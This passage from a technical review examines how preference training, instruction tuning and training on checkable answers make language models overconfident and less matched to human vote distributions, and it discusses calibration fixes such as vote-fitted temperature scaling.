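Reinforcement learning doesn't have to favour the majority. Suppose a model gives A a probability of q, and training compares its answer with the choice of one randomly drawn person from a 60-40 population. A reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise has an expected value of

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The average reward rises linearly with q, the model's probability of answering A. Matching the human split earns 0.52 on average, while always giving the majority answer, A, earns 0.60, which is the highest average reward possible.

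A log-score reward, which is the negative of the log loss, has an expected value of

0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 0.6. With natural logarithms, the human split earns −0.67 and a confidence of 0.99 earns −1.85.

Slocum and colleagues change the penalty instead. The KL penalty combines two terms, one that keeps the trained model close to the starting model and one that rewards a wide spread of answers. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the terms separate weights, β for closeness and α for spread. The optimum for two answers becomes

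π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) × p(y)^(1/α)

where p(y) is the share of people who prefer y. Standard preference training is the case where α = β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the 60-40 example ends at 61-39 instead of 98.9-1.1.

When they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct this way, its answers became more varied and its confidence on factual multiple-choice questions became better calibrated. The best results came from α between β and 1, because answer quality fell when the spread was too wide. Xiao and colleagues tested a related penalty on Llama-2-7B and cut the KL divergence between the trained model and its reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. Both results support the explanation that the standard penalty causes much of the sharpening, but neither study compared the trained model with a human label distribution.

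### Comparisons with people's own choices

Li and colleagues, who used the Van Gogh painting to separate two kinds of disagreement, also tested how different rewards affect the match with people. They started from a released Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters and trained copies of it on the same human choices for the same number of steps. One copy received a reward for exact matches, another received a log-score reward, and a third learned through ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the average JSD between each model's predictions and the human answers to held-out questions.

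| Dataset | Before this training | Exact-match reward | Log-score reward | Fine-tuning on human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US opinion surveys) | 0.060 | 0.182 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| GlobalOpinionQA (surveys in many countries) | 0.087 | 0.225 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 0.038 | 0.129 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| ArtELingo (emotions evoked by paintings) | 0.454 | 0.379 | 0.153 | 0.156 |
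| PARA (beauty of photographs) | 0.541 | 0.296 | 0.104 | 0.086 |

The exact-match reward more than doubled the distance from people on all three text datasets, while the two other methods reduced it. The same pattern appeared in a 2-billion-parameter model, where the distance on OpinionQA rose from 0.066 to 0.104 with the exact-match reward and fell to 0.048 with fine-tuning. The larger model started closer to people than the smaller one but ended further away with the exact-match reward.

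The exact-match reward doesn't always increase the distance from people's answers. In the image datasets, the model's predictions about paintings and photographs started so far from people's answers that learning the most common answer brought them closer. They still ended at least twice as far away as they did with the other two methods. The effect of sharpening therefore depends on how good the match was before training.

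This is the clearest evidence that the choice of reward can destroy a match in level, because the researchers kept the model, data and amount of training the same. But it tests only one part of preference training. The exact-match method uses no pairs of answers and no reward model, and it belongs to the same family as training on checkable answers. The researchers also started from a released model rather than a base model, so the figures don't show how its developers' post-training had already affected the match.

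*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their released, post-trained versions. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in psychology experiments, written out as text. In one experiment, people saw made-up words such as "bunkpunk" and real ones such as "seaplane" and pressed a key to say whether each existed. The researchers scored each model by log loss, based on the probability it gave to each individual response a person made.

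Base models' confidence matched human agreement better than that of their post-trained versions in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The differences were small, with an average effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, the gap between base and instruction-tuned models widened from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models themselves improved with each generation.

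Sharpening can't explain the whole difference. If post-training only made a model more certain, its top answer would stay the same, and it would predict people's choices correctly just as often. The post-trained models' accuracy fell, so post-training must also have changed some of their top answers. In the theory, this happens when the rewarded answers differ from those of the people being predicted. For example, a reward for correct reasoning will move a model away from a common human mistake, and the largest losses were in experiments on reasoning and on language.

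The study's "instruction-tuned" models are finished releases, which usually include preference training too, so the study can't determine how much of the loss comes from each stage. It does show that the loss isn't inevitable. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people's responses better than its starting model did on experiments it had not seen, with an effect size of 0.28. Like the results of Li and colleagues, this suggests that the loss comes from the training target rather than from post-training as such.

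Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, come closest to testing each training stage directly. They used OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released a copy after every stage, and asked each copy to write down how people's answers to a survey question would be distributed. They then measured how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to match the real survey.

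Post-training moved the stated distributions further from people's answers in OpinionQA and a global survey about science and health, but closer in the World Values Survey. The researchers suspect that OLMo's training data suit the populations in some surveys better than others. Results from one model with 7 billion parameters can't settle the question, and base models are often poor at writing out a distribution when asked. The stated distributions also describe other people's answers, while preference training acts on the probabilities of the model's own answers. Those probabilities could become sharper even as the model's descriptions of other people improve.

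### Describing a split and reproducing it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) examines the gap between describing a distribution and drawing from it. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and asked for one answer per call. It answered A in all 200 calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

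When they asked GPT-4o to describe the requested distribution instead, its average total variation distance from the target was only 0.03, but the prompt had already given the shares. A harder test used 100 questions from OpinionQA, where the model had to estimate how people would answer. When it was asked directly for the distribution of responses, its answer was 0.22 away from the survey results. When the researchers instead had it answer as each of 100 individually described Americans and counted the answers, the distance was 0.46.

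*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) supports this finding with annotators' labels. On every dataset tested, the distribution the model wrote out was closer to the human distribution than one built from repeated samples of its answers. A model can therefore retain information about how people split even when its own answers no longer show it.

Preference training sometimes damages the match, however. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of everyday value conflicts, such as personal freedom against loyalty to a group. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising which of two answers expressed the opposing view, even when the prompt described that view. Brief training on recognition questions restored much of the lost ability to take the other side and mostly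 preserved the trained preference.

### Which stage narrows the answers?

Instruction tuning can concentrate a model's probability on one answer before preference training begins. It usually pairs each request with a single response, so a model that sees only one side of a contested question learns to answer that way every time. In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, instruction tuning alone made GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 choose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Preference training had a similar effect in the models they tested. The learned preference also carried over to topics missing from the training data and to answers in the models' own words.

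The training data in those runs were deliberately one-sided, so near-certainty was the right response. Other researchers have studied ordinary post-training by testing models whose developers released a copy after each stage. Jang and colleagues measured how far a model's answers were from a requested distribution. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked 200 factual questions ten times each and counted how many got nearly the same answer all ten times.

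| Models | Measure | Base | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After training on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (Jang and colleagues) | Distance from the requested distribution | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| Zephyr (Liu) | Questions with ten similar answers | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | Stage not used |
| Tulu-3 (Liu) | Questions with ten similar answers | 0% | 0% | Not reported separately | 0.5% |

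The OLMo-2 base model was already a poor sampler, and post-training made it worse. Instruction tuning and DPO each added about 0.09 to the distance, and training on checkable answers added 0.03. Preference training (DPO) therefore accounts for somewhat less than half of the total increase.

Jang and colleagues give two further reasons to blame instruction tuning for part of the problem. First, they added varying amounts of the weight change from OLMo-2's instruction tuning to the base model. The distance rose from 0.236 with none of the change to 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125% of it. Second, they tested Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its average distance still rose from 0.20 to 0.45.

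Additional training does not by itself cause the effect. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on trillions more tokens than its base model, mostly without instructions, and was slightly better at sampling (0.168 compared with 0.203). The instruction-tuned version of the same base model was much worse, at 0.540. Instruction-tuned models don't get worse at every task, however. Llama-3.1-8B came closer to a requested 70-30 split after post-training, and its distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02, but it became worse at the other four tasks.

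Liu attributes the loss of variety to DPO rather than instruction tuning. The Zephyr figures support this, but the counts are small, since 4.0% of 200 questions is eight and 1.5% is three. Liu's measurements of entropy per token are more informative. Entropy fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after instruction tuning and 0.776 after DPO, so DPO caused about 70% of the drop.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a creative writing task and reaches a different conclusion. It measures how many continuations remain plausible as a model writes. In one publicly released series of models, instruction tuning caused the largest drop. DPO and PPO (the standard reinforcement learning method for preference training) caused similar further drops. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences preserved part of the variety.

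These studies measure different things in different models, but all of them find some narrowing in preference training, and most also find it in instruction tuning. The amount of narrowing depends heavily on the training recipe. Tulu-3 is the clearest exception, because only one of 200 questions produced ten similar answers after DPO and training on checkable answers. At the other extreme, Liu found that the share of such questions rose from 1.0% in the base version of Qwen3-14B to 28.5% in the post-trained version, though it was only 1.0% in the post-trained version of Mistral-7B.

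The length of the answers may also affect these percentages, but Liu's results conflict. In a test with 50 questions, the share fell from 32% to 8% when the maximum length rose from 40 to 200 tokens. In a test with 200 questions, the share was still 33.5% with a maximum of 200 tokens.

Of these stage-by-stage results, only those of Kambhatla and colleagues involve human votes. Ten similar answers to a factual question may mean that the model has learned the answer and that people would agree on it too. Loss of variety is evidence about the match only if it also occurs on items where people disagree. The theory predicts that it does, but these tests don't check.

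### What calibration to correct answers adds

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early evidence on how post-training affects confidence. It includes two plots of GPT-4's confidence on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Before post-training, the model's probabilities closely matched its rate of correct answers, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. Afterwards, the error was 0.074. The plots compare the model before and after all of its post-training, so they can't show which stage was responsible.

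Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with five pairs of open models and 22,267 factual questions. ECE rose in every pair.

| Model | ECE of base version | ECE of post-trained version | Wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 → 560 |
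| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 |

LLaMA-3.1-8B's ECE rose partly because its accuracy fell from 55% to 46%. That drop alone would have raised its ECE by up to 10 percentage points. The figures imply that its average confidence also rose, from about 55% to about 72%.

The question's format also affects confidence. The post-trained models received questions in a chat format, while the base models completed a text that began with worked examples. Huang and colleagues also tested three post-trained models in the base models' format. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that changes in the models' weights account for most of the overconfidence. Some of the increase remained in all three models, so post-training did change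 the models themselves, but a comparison that changes the format along with the model may exaggerate the effect of post-training.

In a further experiment, the researchers isolated preference training by adding DPO to an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-3.1, which increased its confident errors from 102 to 132. They also ran DPO on Mistral-7B for ten passes through the data. Its ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the tenth, and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Qwen3-8B was an exception, because adding DPO did not steadily widen the gap between its top two answers.

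A model can match people's votes exactly and still have a high ECE, as Baan and colleagues' oracle did. So although the rise in ECE on factual questions confirms the theory's prediction that post-training makes models more certain, it doesn't measure how far they have moved from people's votes.

### Does the match in order survive?

Most of this evidence concerns the overall level of confidence. To show that preference training disrupts the ranking of items by confidence, a study would have to correlate confidence with human disagreement on the same items before and after training. None of these studies reports that comparison.

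Huang and colleagues do report a different loss of order, in which repeated sampling no longer indicated which answers were likely to be wrong after post-training. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and computed the entropy of the groups. In base models, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 78% of the time. In post-trained models, the figure was 51%, where 50% is chance.

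That result fits the calculation for β = 0.1, in which ten samples look the same on most items even though the probabilities still differ. Liu's findings suggest that token probabilities keep some of the order. On questions where all ten answers were similar, sampling could not separate right answers from wrong ones, but entropy per token did so slightly better than chance, at about 0.60. Both results concern correctness, so they are only indirect evidence about items on which people disagree.

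Some direct evidence suggests that the match in order at least partly survives preference training. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave 13 language models the same texts with 64 different prompts and measured how much each model's labels varied. For most models, the labels varied substantially more on texts where human coders disagreed. The three commercial assistants Burleigh tested also stated lower confidence on decisions where the experts disagreed. Assistant models can therefore show a match in order, although it might have been stronger in their base versions.

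Binz and colleagues' results are compatible with a real loss of the match, because they include changes in models' top answers, which uniform sharpening can't cause. If the reward favours one answer for reasons unrelated to how people vote, such as its tone or factual accuracy, it will raise confidence on some contested items more than on others. Researchers could test this properly with existing models by running each released stage of OLMo-2 on ChaosNLI with the same prompt and correlating the entropy of the token probabilities with the entropy of the 100 human votes on each item.

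## Does reasoning before the answer help?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train them to do this largely by rewarding answers that a program can check. Li and colleagues found that a similar exact-match reward moved a model further from people's answers to opinion surveys. Reasoning could still help, because it lets a model consider how different people would read an item.

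Two 2026 studies together suggest that written reasoning often helps a little, and that training on checkable answers mainly harms predictions for contested items. Their results seem to conflict because they made different comparisons. One compared different models and found that those trained on checkable answers were usually worse at predicting close splits. The other compared each model with itself before and after reasoning, and found that reasoning brought models trained this way closer to the human votes.

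### Asking a model how people will vote

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues asked language models to predict annotators' votes on posts judged for hate speech or emotion, and on pairs of chatbot responses compared for helpfulness. They split the emotion task into three yes-or-no questions, which made five datasets in all, and kept only items with at least four annotators.

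Their 60 settings combine four choices:

- The model has 8, 14, 32, 70 or 671 billion parameters.
- A preference-trained model answers directly, the same model writes out its reasoning first, or a model trained on checkable answers takes its place.
- The prompt either includes five examples of how annotators voted or has none.
- The model states the share of annotators who would choose a label, or it names the most likely label ten times and the researchers count the answers.

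This gives 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 settings, but the researchers ran 54 of them because sampling from the largest models cost too much.

Each setting was tested on 1,000 random items per dataset and 200 contested ones, where at least two annotators disagreed with the majority and the minority share was between a third and a half. The measures were the distance between the predicted and actual shares and, on random items only, the variance correlation.

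Stated shares came closer than sampling to the human votes in 92.5% of comparisons on random items and 98.3% on contested ones. Much of this gap is due to the sampling prompt, in which the researchers asked for the label that annotators would most likely choose. A model that correctly estimated a 60-40 split should name the majority label all ten times, which the researchers would count as a prediction of 100%. As we would expect from that prompt, sampling was better at finding the majority label.

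The next table therefore uses only stated shares. It averages results over the five datasets and, for the language models, over all model sizes. The prompts contained no examples. The last two rows show small text classifiers fine-tuned on the share of annotators who chose each label.

| Method | Variance correlation, random items | Distance, random items | Distance, contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
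| Preference-trained, direct answer | 0.224 | 0.254 | 0.260 |
| Preference-trained, written reasoning | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.211 |
| Trained on checkable answers | 0.240 | 0.228 | 0.246 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on human shares | 0.288 | 0.195 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-V3, fine-tuned on human shares | 0.346 | 0.184 | 0.175 |

The language models' average variance correlations were modest on every dataset, ranging from about 0.10 for ambiguous emotion to 0.37 for hate speech. Having few votes per item would lower these correlations even for a good model. Training on checkable answers did not lower the average correlation in these results.

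The small classifiers, trained on 1,250 to 2,000 items with several votes each, did better than the language models on most datasets. The main exception was chatbot preferences, where the classifiers' variance correlations on random items were only 0.003 and 0.020, while the language models averaged 0.14 to 0.18 without training on any of the votes.

### What does an 18% win rate mean?

On contested items, models trained on checkable answers beat their preference-trained counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. The paper's full results show that a win meant beating the better of the counterpart's two runs, one with written reasoning and one without. If all three methods were equally good, the win rate would therefore be about 33% rather than 50%.

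The models trained on checkable answers did clearly worse than preference-trained models that wrote out their reasoning first, winning 11 of 50 comparisons. They did about as well as preference-trained models that answered directly, winning 25 of 50.

Most of the losses came from the smaller models. DeepSeek-R1, the largest, won 5 of its 10 comparisons, while the other four models together won 4 of 40. Those four were existing Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on text that R1 generated, so only R1 had itself gone through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. At the smallest size, the "preference-trained" model was a version of Tulu-3, whose post-training also includes a stage with checkable answers. The 18% figure is therefore weak evidence about the effect of rewarding checkable answers, and may be better evidence of what happens when a smaller model learns from a larger one's reasoning.

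The result also reverses on random items, where the models trained on checkable answers matched or beat the better of the two runs on distance in 62% of comparisons.

The choice of contested items helps to explain the reversal. The minority share on these items is always between a third and a half, so a model that answered 50% every time would never be off by more than 0.17. All three language-model averages in the table are above 0.17. A model can therefore get a low distance on this set by predicting middling shares for every item, without recognising which items are contested. ModernBERT probably did this with chatbot preferences. Its distance on the contested items was only 0.094, but its predictions had almost no correlation with disagreement on the random items.

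Ni and colleagues also read the reasoning for 40 hate-speech items on which R1 and its preference-trained counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave very different predictions. V3 predicted more disagreement on 87.5% of them. R1 usually applied the written guidelines as if every annotator would interpret them the same way, so it often predicted no hate-speech votes for a post without slurs or profanity. V3's reasoning more often covered how people from different backgrounds might react, such as annotators who would see mockery of "the left" as an attack on a group.

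Predicting more disagreement helps on contested items but hurts on clear ones. No annotator labelled the post "DEFEND EUROPA" hate speech, yet one preference-trained model predicted that 60% would. Its counterpart, trained on checkable answers, predicted 30%.

### Does more reasoning help?

The same preference-trained model's predictions were closer to the human shares with written reasoning than without it in 72% of comparisons on random items and 70% on contested ones. Improvement on both sets is better evidence that reasoning helps than improvement on contested items alone, because moving every prediction towards 50% could improve the contested items but would make clear ones worse.

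But the benefit depended on the prompt. On contested items, written reasoning did better in 24 of 25 comparisons when the prompt had no examples, and in only 11 of 25 when it had five. The examples may already have supplied some of what reasoning adds, though the study didn't test this.

Making the reasoning longer produced a statistically significant improvement in only one of eight comparisons. The researchers used models trained on checkable answers and made them continue reasoning by replacing the end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait". They did this once or twice per item and compared the results on four measures.

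A larger benchmark, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), gave similar results. It combined 20 datasets of human answers, including ChaosNLI, and scored how well models predicted each group's responses. A score of 0 is no better than giving every option the same probability, and 100 is an exact match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 in its ordinary mode and 39.5 when allowed 4,000 tokens for reasoning. Across the benchmark, scores rose with model size but not with extra computation when answering.

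Choosing the prediction with the highest-graded reasoning doesn't seem to help either. In mathematics, a common method is to generate several solutions and keep the one whose steps look most correct. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Qwen3-32B's predictions of human label distributions. The model predicted each distribution ten times, and a second model graded every step of the reasoning. On the VariErr data, the distance from the human votes was 0.22 for both a single prediction and the highest-graded one. Always choosing the closest of the ten would have cut the distance to 0.11, so the grades failed to identify better predictions that were available.

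Averaging the ten predictions reduced the distance to 0.20 and also helped on the three other datasets, which covered sarcasm, irony and paraphrases. Some of this gain is mathematically guaranteed, because the average prediction can never be farther from the votes than the individual predictions are on average.

### The same model before and after reasoning

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI. They had each model answer immediately, then reason and answer again. Both times, they read the model's scores for the answer letters and compared the resulting distribution with the 100 human votes for each item.

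JSD fell in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions came from Seed-OSS-36B. The table shows averages over all seven models. Its JSD for equal probabilities is approximate, obtained by squaring the distances that Nie and colleagues reported.

| Part of ChaosNLI | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | JSD before | JSD after | JSD of equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
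| MNLI | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.09 |
| SNLI | 0.660 | 0.767 | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.14 |
| αNLI | 0.819 | 0.877 | 0.102 | 0.087 | 0.10 |

Better accuracy does not fully explain the improvement. On the MNLI part, five of the seven models became less accurate after reasoning, but JSD still fell for four of those five.

However, the result is hard to interpret because of how the researchers calculated probabilities. They divided each raw score by the sum of the scores instead of using the softmax. Suppose a model's scores for three labels are 20, 16 and 14. The softmax gives 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%, which are the probabilities the model would use to choose among those labels. Dividing by the sum gives 40%, 32% and 28%. Adding 50 to every score would leave the softmax probabilities unchanged but change the others to 35%, 33% and 32%.

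Chen and colleagues argue that the softmax can change the entropy of the scores, whereas dividing by the sum preserves it. But raw scores have no entropy until they are converted into probabilities, and their method can make a nearly certain model look undecided.

The table suggests that this happened. Before reasoning, the models' JSD was almost the same as that of equal probabilities. (The paper defines JSD as the square-root distance, but its values fit the version without the root. With the root, 0.078 on MNLI would make the models about as close to the votes as a second panel of 100 people, even though their top label was wrong on a third of the items.) If the calculated probabilities started out almost even, moving some weight to a usually correct answer would reduce JSD even if the models had become no better at representing disagreement. Their softmax probabilities could even have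 moved further from the votes.

The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of reasoning, because these models normally reason before answering and forcing an immediate answer puts them at a disadvantage. For instance, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the MNLI part rose from 44% to 67% once it could reason.

### Giving one model another's reasoning

Chen and colleagues then separated the effect of the reasoning text from that of the model reading it. They gave each of the seven models the reasoning that every model had written, which made 49 combinations per dataset, and measured accuracy and JSD for each. An analysis of variance divided the differences among the 49 results into a part due to the text, a part due to the model and a remainder:

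share due to the text = variation between texts / total variation

On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, the reasoning text accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy, so two models that read the same reasoning nearly always reached the same accuracy. For JSD, the model accounted for 83.3% of the variation and the text for only 8.7%. On the other two parts, the model accounted for 68% and 77% of the variation in JSD.

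The texts' endings explain the result for accuracy, because they usually state a conclusion, such as "So, A must be the correct choice", that another model can simply repeat. The first half of the MNLI reasoning explained only 4% of the variation in accuracy, while the first nine-tenths explained 65% and the whole text explained 99.5%. The reasoning rarely stated how likely the other labels were, so the model reading it had little guidance on how to divide the remaining probability.

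The JSD result is less certain, again because of how the researchers calculated probabilities. If one model's raw scores are typically larger than another's, its distributions can look flatter whatever text it reads, which would make the choice of model seem to matter more than it does. The rank correlation avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the labels within an item, and the choice of model still accounted for 71% of its variation on the MNLI part and 82% on the SNLI part. The conclusion that reasoning mostly settles the top answer therefore still holds, at least where there are three labels.

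### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies share two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Reasoning lowered both models' JSD on all three parts of ChaosNLI compared with their own immediate answers. On Ni and colleagues' contested items, however, the two models together won only 1 of 20 comparisons with the better run of their preference-trained counterparts. These results are compatible because the second compares each model with a different model.

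Chen and colleagues had no preference-trained models for comparison, so their study can't show the effect of training on checkable answers. The closest comparison in the other study is between preference-trained models with and without written reasoning, and reasoning usually helped there too.

The two studies also read the distribution differently. A stated share is a prediction about annotators, whereas the scores for answer letters describe the model's own choice after it has read one particular piece of reasoning. Its overall probability for an answer y to item x depends on every piece of reasoning r that it might have written:

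P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to a 99% probability for A half the time and a 99% probability for B the other half. The probabilities after any one run would show near-certainty, but over many runs the model would choose A and B equally often. Measuring a reasoning model's uncertainty accurately therefore requires generating the reasoning several times.

Repeated reasoning doesn't necessarily produce as much variety as a group of people does, though. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked 25 to 30 people to rate how likely one event was to follow from another, such as heavier traffic after a highway accident. Eight reasoning models each rated the same 210 items 30 times. The models' ratings were almost never as varied as people's, and Gemini 3's were less varied on every item. On a sample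 of 30 items, more reasoning effort did not significantly change any model's median rating, but the researchers did not report whether it changed the spread.

The results also depend on the choice of items. Ni and colleagues selected yes-or-no items with close votes, where confident predictions do badly. On the αNLI part of ChaosNLI, where many votes are nearly unanimous, being more certain of the right answer helps. JSD fell most there, by about 15%, compared with 8% on MNLI and 10% on SNLI.

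### Predicting a split and being unsure

Reasoning can remove a model's uncertainty about its own answer without improving its prediction of people's answers. For example, working through 17 × 24 gives the right product but doesn't show how many students will get it wrong.

Reasoning seems to help models judge whether their answers are correct. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated to correctness on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. When Qwen3-32B used its reasoning mode on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, its ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.063, while its accuracy rose only from 71% to 77%.

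This doesn't contradict the finding that models trained on checkable answers struggled when people were closely split. As Ni and colleagues point out, matching confidence to correctness and predicting human disagreement are separate abilities.

A predicted share can also be uncertain itself. If a model predicts that 50% of annotators will call a post hateful, the prediction may be based on good evidence of an even split, or on no evidence about how they will vote. Baan and colleagues also point out this ambiguity.

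Repeating a prediction can help to show whether an average of 50% reflects a consistent prediction of an even split or uncertainty about which way people will vote. Ten predictions of 50% suggest the first, while five of 10% and five of 90% suggest the second. Ruiz and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's predictions varied more on items where they were further from the human votes, so the variation gave some indication of when to distrust them.

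The length of a model's reasoning may also help show which items people disagree on, even when its repeated answers vary too little. In the study by Kamath and colleagues, Gemini 3 wrote longer reasoning for items on which people's ratings were more spread out, with a rank correlation of 0.50. Most of the other models had correlations of at least 0.30. However, reasoning could also be longer because an item is difficult to work through, and the study did not test whether length would identify contested items in ordinary labelling tasks.

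## Can the match be restored after training?

Correcting a model after training can bring its probabilities much closer to the shares of people who chose each answer, and some corrections need only one human vote per item. These corrections mostly adjust the model's overall level of confidence. Changing which items the model is least sure of requires more information about individual items, and there is less evidence that this works.

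### Why majority labels set the temperature too low

Developers usually fit a model's temperature to majority labels, which makes the temperature too low to match human votes. Suppose that on every item, people split 70-30 between two labels and the model has a score gap of 4 between them. Suppose also that the model's top label is the majority label on 90% of items. The best temperature makes the model's confidence equal the share of labels that match its answers. With majority labels, that share is 90%, which requires T = 1.8. With individual people's votes, the share is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%, which requires T = 6.0.

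Tao and colleagues prove a version of this result. They assume that a group of ambiguous items has the same majority label, that a share q of annotators choose it, and that the model gives it a probability above q on every item. On these items, the loss against majority labels keeps falling as T falls. The loss against the votes is lowest when the model's probability is close to q, which requires a higher T.

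The assumption about the model's confidence is stronger than necessary. For an item with raw scores z, vote shares π and majority label m, the two losses differ by

loss against votes − loss against majority label = (1/T) × Σ_c π_c (z_m − z_c)

If the model scores the majority label above the dissenters' labels on average, this difference grows as the temperature T falls. In that case, switching from majority labels to votes always raises the best temperature.

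Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures for a ResNet-50 on half of the CIFAR-10H images and got 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with label distributions. If an image's top two labels differ in score by 6 and its other labels are negligible, the higher temperature lowers confidence from 95% to 87%.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested nine combinations of model and dataset. In all nine, the temperature fitted to votes was higher than the one fitted to majority labels, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. Using the vote-fitted temperature improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003 on CIFAR-10H, but by 0.045 to 0.134 on ChaosNLI. The ChaosNLI figures probably overstate the effect of fitting to votes instead of majority labels, because Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different items and with different losses. When Tao and colleagues fitted both on the same ChaosNLI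 items, the temperatures for DeBERTa were 3.81 for majority labels and 5.28 for votes, a ratio of 1.4.

Ordinary temperature scaling can also move a model away from the votes. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), it cut one model's ECE from 0.193 to 0.079 but raised the JSD between the model's predictions and the annotators' votes from 0.490 to 0.528. Simpler models trained on soft labels mostly moved closer to the votes.

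### The three-cluster example

Tao and colleagues show where the error comes from with an artificial dataset in which the labels of one of three clusters split 70-30. Fitting the temperature to majority labels lowered ordinary ECE but raised ECE against a random annotator's label from 6.26% to 9.64%.

The higher figure is close to what a model with full confidence in every answer would produce. If the clusters are equally large, such a model is 30 percentage points too confident on a third of the data points, for an average error of 10 percentage points. The network's original predictions carried some uncertainty, and the fitted temperature removed much of it. Two other standard corrections, Platt scaling and histogram binning, also gave errors near 9.7%, concentrated in the ambiguous cluster.

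A second proposition states that, after a correction fitted to majority labels, the gap between confidence and agreement grows with the entropy of the votes. It has two assumptions:

- The model's confidence is roughly independent of that entropy. This amounts to having no match in order, whereas trained classifiers are somewhat less confident on contested items. The paper remarks that lower confidence on such items would make the gap grow faster, but it would make the gap grow more slowly.
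- The majority label's share falls as entropy rises. This always holds with two labels but can fail with three. A 60-20-20 split has higher entropy than a 50-50 split, and also a larger majority.

The gap did grow in practice. After ordinary temperature scaling, it was about 2 percentage points on nearly unanimous CIFAR-10H images and about 18 on the most contested ones. On ChaosNLI, where most items are contested, it was between 19 and 25 points.

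### Three corrections and the labels they need

Tao and colleagues propose three corrections that leave the model's weights unchanged.

- **Monte Carlo temperature scaling** fits the temperature to individual votes. It needs at least one randomly chosen annotator's vote for each item.
- **Dirichlet-Soft** needs a label distribution for each item. It replaces the raw scores z with Wz + b, so each label's new score can depend on all the old ones. This means fitting 12 numbers for three labels and 110 for ten.
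- **Label-smooth temperature scaling** needs only majority labels. It takes the model's average doubt about the majority label, ε, as an estimate of human disagreement. It then fits the temperature to targets that spread ε evenly over all the labels and give the rest to the majority label.

The table shows ECE against a random annotator's label, in percent.

| Dataset and model | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from one vote per item | Dirichlet-Soft | Label-smooth temperature |
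|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.29 | 1.45 | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.48 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 2.37 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 10.55 | 2.82 | 2.57 | 4.16 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 11.63 | 3.20 | 3.19 | 2.65 |
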